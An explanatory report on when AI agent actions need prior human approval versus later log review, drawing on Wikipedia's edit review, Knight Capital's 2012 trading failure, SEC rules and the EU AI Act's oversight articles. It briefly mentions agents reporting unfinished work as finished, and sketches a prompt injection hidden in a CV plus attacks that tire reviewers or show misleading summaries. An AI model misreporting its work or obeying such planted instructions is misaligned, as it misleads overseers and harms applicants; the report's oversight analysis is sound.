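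A small shortage of reviewers can produce a long queue. As a hypothetical example, if 100 edits arrived each day and volunteers reviewed 95 of them, 1,825 edits would be waiting after a year, and a new edit would wait about 19 days for review.

Finnish Wikipedia deals with its backlog by letting a bot approve edits. Volunteers are now rewriting the bot. Under their planned rules, for example, it would approve edits that change only references, but a person would judge edits to the best articles or edits that a model predicts are likely to be reverted. Claude Code's automated check sorts an agent's actions in much the same way and for the same reason.

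Where edits appear immediately, people usually remove obvious damage quickly. A 2009 study in The Signpost, Wikipedia's newspaper, found that vandalism on the English edition lasted a median of four minutes, though some subtle cases lasted months or years. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (Zhou, Chen and Budak, 2026) followed newcomers on English Wikipedia after they had asked a volunteer mentor a question. Among their edits that other editors reverted within 48 hours, the median delay was 105 minutes. People who ask for help probably make fewer crude edits than vandals, and honest mistakes take longer to spot.

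Software also does part of this work. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) examines periods when an anti-vandalism bot was down. Reverts took almost twice as long, but people eventually made them.

These delays allow a rough comparison of the two systems. If a bad edit stays up for 105 minutes on an article with 1,000 readers a day, about 73 people see it, and prior approval would have spared them all. But if a newcomer corrects an error in the same article and her correction waits 29 minutes for approval, 20 more people read the error. If it waits 13 days, 13,000 do. Approval delays corrections as well as bad edits, so a slow queue can easily expose more readers to errors than it protects.

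### Why reverting works, and when nobody does it

Reviewing edits afterwards suits Wikipedia because the article itself can always be corrected. The old text is always available, and an editor can restore it without anyone else's cooperation. Most single edits can do little harm, and thousands of people are checking them.

But a revert doesn't reach people who have already read the page. Someone who looked up a drug dose during those 105 minutes may have acted on it. Under the three classes of action used for rollback, the edit is reversible, but its effect on that reader may not be.

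The bigger weakness of reviewing edits afterwards is that somebody has to notice the problem. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,181 citations of scientific papers that journals later withdrew, usually for error or misconduct. In 71.6% of cases, the article at some point relied on the withdrawn paper without a warning to readers. Those citations lasted a median of 3.68 years before somebody removed them or added a warning in the text. The repair takes seconds, so nearly all of that time was the wait for someone to look and realise that something was wrong, which is *r* and *d* in the timing condition.

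Shi and colleagues counted only corrections that a reader would see in the main text, so Wikipedia looks slower than it would if they had also counted warnings in the reference list. A bot adds these warnings, and editors tended to repair flagged citations sooner than others. They were slower to repair citations of papers that other scientists had cited often, perhaps because a famous source looks safe.

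Approval would have prevented few of these problems. In 51.5% of all cases, the editor added the citation before the journal withdrew the paper, so an approver would have had no reason to object. An approver could have refused only the 20.1% that editors added after the withdrawal without a warning. A later reviewer can also use information that wasn't available when the edit was made.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

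In a March 2003 thread on the mailing list Wikipedia-l, *The dangers of bots, and robustness of the system*, a developer admitted that his test program had been editing the live encyclopedia by mistake. He stopped it and went to undo the damage, but other volunteers were reverting the edits faster than he could. Nine years later, a stockbroker also ran faulty software on a live system, but in that case nobody could undo the damage.

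Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the market, reconstructed a failure at the firm in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller orders and send them to the exchanges. In late July 2012, a technician installing new code on the router's eight servers missed one, and no second person checked the work.

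The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on. Any order carrying that signal to the eighth server would therefore start Power Peg, which could no longer detect when the customer's order was complete and so would not stop sending orders.

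After the market opened at 9:30 on August 1, Knight received 212 such orders from its customers, and in about 45 minutes the router turned them into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion in shares it didn't want, and it owed about $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without having them. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had nearly an hour and a half of warning, during which it could have prevented this by copying the right code to one server. From about 8:01, its systems sent 97 automatic e-mails to a group of staff, naming the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

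Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account on their monitoring screen. But the screen didn't show the account's limit, gave no automatic warning, fell behind when trading was heavy and couldn't stop an order. Knight also had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while the router kept trading.

One of their attempts made things worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which is often a sensible first response when something breaks after an update. But the old code on those servers also contained Power Peg, so orders sent to them now triggered it too. A rollback restores the earlier version's faults, including any that the newer version had kept inactive.

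### Why most of the trades stood

Exchanges can cancel, or "break", a trade that is clearly a mistake. According to the Federal Register (2010), the US government's official journal, they do so only if the trade's price is far enough from a reference price, usually that of the last sale. Most of Knight's trades were mistakes in quantity rather than price. Only 37 of the 154 stocks moved by more than 10% in price while Knight made up more than half of their trading.

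City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades* reports that the New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six. One of the six was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares had jumped from $3.50 to $14.76.

A looser test for breaking trades would have helped Knight at the expense of whoever was on the other side. A pension fund that sold shares to Knight at a normal price had done nothing wrong, and might already have spent the money. Regulators had also seen the effects of an unclear test in the "flash crash" of May 2010, when prices quickly collapsed and recovered, and exchanges broke only trades at least 60% away from earlier prices. According to an SEC document on the later reform, traders had no clear guidelines for that decision. After Knight's failure, Mary Schapiro, then head of the SEC, said that defined rules had now given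 the market certainty about which trades could be broken (quoted in *SEC*, a 2012 notice from the law firm CMS).

Knight could only compensate by selling the unwanted shares. The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) explains that the loss seems to have come from selling them for less than Knight had paid, because its own buying had pushed up many of the prices.

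### The market access rule

The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident, Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It dates from November 2010 and requires brokers who can send orders directly to an exchange to have automated checks that stop a bad order before it leaves. The table compares the main checks with what Knight had in place.

| What the checks must block | What Knight had |
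|---|---|
| Orders that take a customer or the broker past a preset financial limit | A 2-million-dollar limit on the account where the position built up, with nothing to enforce it |
| Orders outside set bounds of price or size | A price cap that didn't apply to the 212 orders |
| Orders that look like duplicates | No adequate comparison between what entered the router and what left it |

Knight's unwanted position grew by an average of almost 2.5 million dollars a second that morning. At that rate, it would have passed the account's limit within the first second, and an enforced limit would have taken effect faster than anyone watching a screen could have reacted.

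The position of the checks also mattered. Knight screened orders at several points before they reached the router, and there was nothing wrong with the 212 orders, so a person could have correctly approved every one without preventing the failure. The SEC therefore faulted Knight for having no adequate check at the last point before the market. Agent software can also fail between approval and the action taking effect.

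Nobody proposes that people should approve each order. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers spent 16 seconds on a short description. At that rate, one person would need two years without a break to approve 4 million trades, and the prices would be out of date by then. An approver would also have noticed little wrong, since each small order looked ordinary and only the total was absurd. Software can easily add up the total because every order gives the stock, the quantity, the price, and whether to buy or sell.

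People still make the decisions that come up rarely. They set the limits, and the rule requires them to review at least once a year whether the checks work, with the chief executive certifying the result. This review can lead to better checks, but it comes far too late to correct a trade. The SEC also concluded that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the whole failure, which would have taken a single approval of a change that affected every later order.

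Later review can be too narrow, though. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly 7.5 million dollars when one of its desks accidentally traded on leftover test data. Knight fixed that desk's system and added an item to a checklist, but didn't ask whether its other systems could also send out mistaken orders. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only a repeat of the same problem. Knight settled the case for 12 million dollars without admitting or denying the findings. SEC (2013) describes the case as the first enforcement action under the rule.

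### What carries over to AI agents

Hard limits carry over well to any agent action that software can count. A company could cap each payment its agent makes, cap the day's total, and hold any payment that repeats an earlier invoice number. These checks don't depend on the reason for a payment. They would stop an agent caught in a loop, the failure most like that of Knight's router, without tiring human reviewers.

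They are much less useful against a single action whose meaning makes it wrong. When the conference agent e-mails attendees' medical needs to a sponsor, it sends one message of normal length to a known address, so no cap on the number of messages would catch it. A few numbers completely describe a stock order, and Wikipedia edits vary more but can all be reversed with the same undo button. An agent, by contrast, may edit a file, pay a supplier and write to a customer within a minute. Its software has to identify the type of each action before it can apply the right limit or rely on an undo, and it can get that wrong.

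When an agent edits shared text or code, FlaggedRevs may be a better model than the permission prompt. Like a merge gate, it delays publication without stopping the work.

Wikipedia's way of granting trust is harder to apply to AI agents. Most newcomers take a long time to make 300 edits, and the same person will make the next one. An agent taking 6 actions a minute would reach 300 in 50 minutes. Its developer might then replace the model, leaving a record that describes the old one.

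A company's log also has fewer readers than Wikipedia. Bad edits disappear within minutes or hours because many people happen to see them, whereas an agent's log may have one reader, who has other work. The retracted papers are probably the closer comparison for a subtle mistake in such a log. Knight's unread e-mails show that a company can add automatic alerts and still have nobody whose job is to open them.

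An automatic stop also leaves the work in whatever state it had reached. When Knight's router stopped, the company still held billions of dollars in unwanted positions. An agent that hits a limit halfway through moving customer records between two systems may leave some customers in neither. Whoever sets the limit should therefore also decide what state the agent should leave the work in when it stops.

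## European law on logging and human oversight

The market access rule lists the checks that brokers must install. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers far more kinds of software and leaves more of the choice of checks to the companies that make and use it. The Act doesn't define "agent", but Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents meet every part of the Act's definition of an AI system.

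The EU AI Act's logging and oversight rules apply only to *high-risk* systems, a classification that depends more on a system's use than on its technology. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that tidies a shared drive would normally fall outside both, while one that screens job applicants falls under Annex III. The Act calls the company that develops a system and puts its name on it the *provider*, and the company that uses it the *deployer*.

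### When the duties apply

As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I systems. In late July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Omnibus didn't change the wording of the four articles on logging and oversight.

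If a system is on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a provider that first sells a hiring agent in November 2027 can keep selling the same design in 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Providers often replace the language model inside an agent, and the Omnibus doesn't specify whether that counts as a significant change.

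### What the four articles require

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
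| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these logs should help people identify situations in which the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor it after sale, and help the deployer monitor its operation. For most systems, the article doesn't list what an entry must contain, so a log could comply and still lack details a reviewer needs to reconstruct an agent's run.

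Nannini and colleagues interpret Article 12 more broadly, arguing that the log must show why an agent chose one tool over another or abandoned a plan. But the article requires a record of events, not reasons. They also claim that no current agent framework produces an adequate audit trail, though they don't report testing any. Their advice to check the state of the affected system independently is easier to defend, since agents sometimes report work as finished when it isn't.

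Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee high-risk systems "during the period in which they are in use". The provider must enable them to understand a system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to override or reverse the output and to stop the system "in a safe state". An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records, leaving some in neither system, would probably fail that last requirement. But all these requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

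The article doesn't specify how many errors an overseer has to catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer is sufficiently aware of automation bias. An approver who misses most of the dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, could therefore appear compliant.

*Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Each company has to keep only the logs under its control, so a deployer whose agent runs on the provider's servers may depend on the provider for most of the record.

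If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, Article 26 also requires it to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. A deployer that reads its logs is more likely to find such a reason, but the article doesn't specify how often anyone should read them.

### The two-person rule

None of the four articles requires a person to approve each action of a high-risk system. Article 14(5) comes closest. It covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database, and bars the deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it.

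Suppose a stadium lawfully uses cameras to look for fans it has banned. The software can compare thousands of faces without anyone's approval, but two members of staff must each confirm a match before a guard turns the person away. In this report's terms, synchronous approval applies to the stadium's response but not to the search.

The word "separately" matters because a second verifier who copies the first catches no additional false matches. If each verifier independently catches 60% of false matches, together they catch 84%, because only 16% get past both. Two verifiers also reject more correct matches than one does. If each independently rejects 10% of correct matches, the stadium loses 19% of them.

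The logging rules are also stricter for these systems. Article 12 requires their logs to include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the identity of the people who verified the match. It doesn't expressly require the logs of other high-risk systems to name the overseer.

The two-person rule for biometric identification doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A stadium would therefore need two people to confirm a match before turning away a fan, while police might not need them before stopping a suspect. Nannini and colleagues overstate the obligation to have a person intervene first when they describe it as absolute for biometric identification.

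Article 26 also allows later authorisation when police use biometrics to search recorded footage for a particular suspect. They must request it beforehand or within 48 hours, except when first identifying a potential suspect from objective facts. The request goes to a judicial authority, or to an administrative one whose decisions are binding and subject to court review. If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. Deleting the data does not undo an interview that officers have already held with the wrong person.

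### A hiring agent with daily log review

Suppose a supermarket chain receives 40 job applications a day. Its agent compares each CV with the job requirements, ranks the applicants, books interviews for the best and e-mails rejections to about 30 others. Nobody approves these actions beforehand, but a recruiter reads the log the next morning. Would this satisfy Article 14?

The company has a reasonable case based on the Act's wording. Parliament and the member states required prior confirmation for biometric matches but not for hiring. A recital calls the biometric rule an "enhanced human oversight requirement", which implies that ordinary oversight can involve less. Article 14 also refers to *reversing* an output, which a person can do only after the system has produced it. Nannini and colleagues accept that the Act doesn't require prior approval everywhere. In their reading, a company may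 rely on later review if its risk assessment finds the remaining risk acceptable.

The case against relying on later review alone starts with Article 14's aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including the right not to suffer discrimination. Nannini and colleagues argue that later review isn't enough for an irreversible action, such as e-mailing an outsider, if it leaves an unacceptable risk to those rights. In such cases, they recommend confirmation before high-impact actions, an undo function where possible, and limits on the agent's autonomy that the deployer can adjust.

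The article's requirement that people be able to stop the system poses another difficulty. If the agent starts rejecting everyone at 11 in the evening, a recruiter who learns of it at nine the next morning is too late to prevent the overnight rejections. The company could reply that being able to stop the system doesn't require someone to watch it all night. That is a fair reading of the clause on its own, but it is harder to reconcile with the duty to make oversight effective while the system is in use.

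Daily log review alone would therefore probably not be enough if the agent sends rejections unattended. The company's position is weaker still because holding the e-mails until the recruiter has read them adds no work for her. If she spends two minutes on each rejection, she needs an hour a day whether she reads them before or after they go out. The applicants wait only one more night, so it is difficult to call the safeguard disproportionate.

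The same company could reasonably oversee the agent's other actions less strictly. The table below shows one way to apply the Act's proportionality test, which doesn't sort actions like this.

| Agent's action | What the recruiter can repair the next morning | Oversight that seems proportionate |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the applicants | She can change the ranking before anyone uses it | Log review |
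| Books an interview | She can move or cancel it, with some inconvenience to the applicant | Log review |
| Rejects an applicant | She can write again, but the applicant may have accepted another job | Approval before the e-mail goes out |

Nannini and colleagues would go further and set the level of oversight for each individual action. In their example of a credit-scoring agent, a score close to the cut-off needs closer attention because an error is more likely to change the outcome. A hiring agent could similarly send borderline applicants to the recruiter. But if the agent confidently marked down everyone with a gap in their employment history, those applicants would fall far below the cut-off and the recruiter would not review them.

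They also suggest that an agent should continue any work that doesn't depend on an action awaiting approval. The supermarket's agent could rank Tuesday's applicants while Monday's rejections wait. But if it also fills every interview slot overnight, the recruiter who overturns a rejection on Tuesday will have no interview to offer. The software would need to detect that the two actions compete for the same slots, even though neither uses the other's output.

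Draft European standards may eventually settle some of these questions. Among them, prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging in more detail. Once the EU cites a finished standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. But in early 2026, prEN 18229-1 was still a confidential working draft. Nannini and colleagues infer from the Act what it will have to contain, so the draft doesn't independently support their reading of Article 14.

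Until a regulator or court decides otherwise, providers will usually judge for themselves whether their systems comply. Nannini and colleagues expect nearly all Annex III systems to go through an internal assessment, with outside assessors required only for some biometric systems. When they wrote in April 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents and described its thinking about them as "only preliminary".

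The supermarket has to consider oversight before December 2027 because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies. It restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing. Spain's data protection authority also issued guidance on agents in February 2026. According to Nannini and colleagues, the guidance is that an agent shouldn't do all three of the following without human oversight: process untrusted input, access sensitive data and take autonomous action affecting people. A hiring agent can easily do all three, since strangers write the CVs, some CVs mention illness or disability, and the agent decides who gets an interview.

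### Three uses of a log

A company can use its log to prove who was responsible, to find patterns, or to prevent harm. A log that comes too late to prevent harm can still serve the other two purposes.

A company may have to establish *responsibility* for a decision months after it was made. If a rejected applicant complains in March about a decision made in November, the company needs to know what the agent did, which instructions it had, and whether anybody reviewed the result. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. The company needs to show who the reviewer was, what she had the authority to decide, what should have made her intervene, and whom she could turn to for help.

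Such a record can also put the blame on the wrong person. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis by Fink, who warns that the overseer may become a "liability sponge", taking responsibility for failures she had no realistic chance of preventing. A log showing that the recruiter approved 30 rejections in 40 seconds is evidence that she clicked, but also that the company gave her a task she wasn't really doing.

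A day's logs can be too few to reveal a pattern of bias. Suppose an agent screening job applicants should reject about 70% of them, but it rejects 90% of those with employment gaps. If ten people with gaps apply each day, it rejects about nine of them. A fair system would reject at least nine out of ten about 15% of the time, so the recruiter can't conclude much from one day. After ten days, the agent has rejected about 90 out of 100, which is almost impossible to explain by chance. By then, about 20 more people have been rejected than should have been.

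Requiring a person to approve each rejection might not have helped those 20 people, because each rejection could have had a plausible explanation. Only someone who compared many decisions would have seen the problem. Once a reviewer finds it in the log, the company can suspend the agent, correct it and reconsider the applicants whose jobs are still open. The review comes too late for the others, but it can protect later applicants.

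*Preventing harm* depends on the timing condition. If the agent misreads a qualification and rejects a good candidate at 11 p.m., a recruiter who reads the log entry at 9 the next morning can probably still interview her. If the recruiter doesn't read it for six weeks, the job will probably be filled. The six-month retention period keeps the evidence available for a while but doesn't affect how soon anyone reads it.

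Applicants can also help find mistakes. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them. A rejected applicant who knows that an agent read her CV has a reason to question the result, and she knows her own qualifications better than the recruiter does. Her complaint could show the company which log entry to check.

A more detailed log makes all three uses easier, but it also stores more personal information about people the company didn't hire. Nannini and colleagues warn that an exhaustive record could conflict with the GDPR's requirement to keep personal data to a minimum. The supermarket could, for example, record which CV the agent read and which qualification it used without copying the whole CV into every entry.

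### The Singapore Consensus

The Act leaves companies to work out what is proportionate. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), offers some help. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from AI companies and government safety institutes. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, the last of which is human oversight.

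Bengio and colleagues warn about approval fatigue and cite Google DeepMind's work on attacks that exploit human reviewers by tiring them or showing them a harmless-looking summary. A dishonest applicant could produce such a summary by hiding instructions in a CV that make the agent describe him as an excellent match. A recruiter who read only the summary would then approve the interview.

They propose graduated autonomy, in which the operator chooses among several forms of oversight based on the task's length and stakes. A person might review the plan before work starts, change a proposed action, or redirect the agent partway through. The agent might flag irreversible actions and its own uncertainty. For the supermarket, this would lead to much the same arrangement as in the table above, with the agent ranking applicants on its own and the recruiter deciding on rejections.

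The evidence behind this advice is mixed. Bengio and colleagues rely partly on Anthropic's figures for how often experienced users interrupt Claude, but those figures don't show that these users catch more problems. The companion report mainly surveys what developers and governments already do, and wide agreement on a practice doesn't show that it prevents harm.

The Consensus is guidance that its contributors describe as "not a policy document", so a company can disregard it without breaking any law. The AI Act will bind providers and deployers of high-risk systems, but it gives them less practical direction than the Consensus does on when an agent should stop and ask. Bengio and colleagues conclude that regulation has yet to catch up with companies' practice of gradually giving more autonomy to agents that prove reliable.
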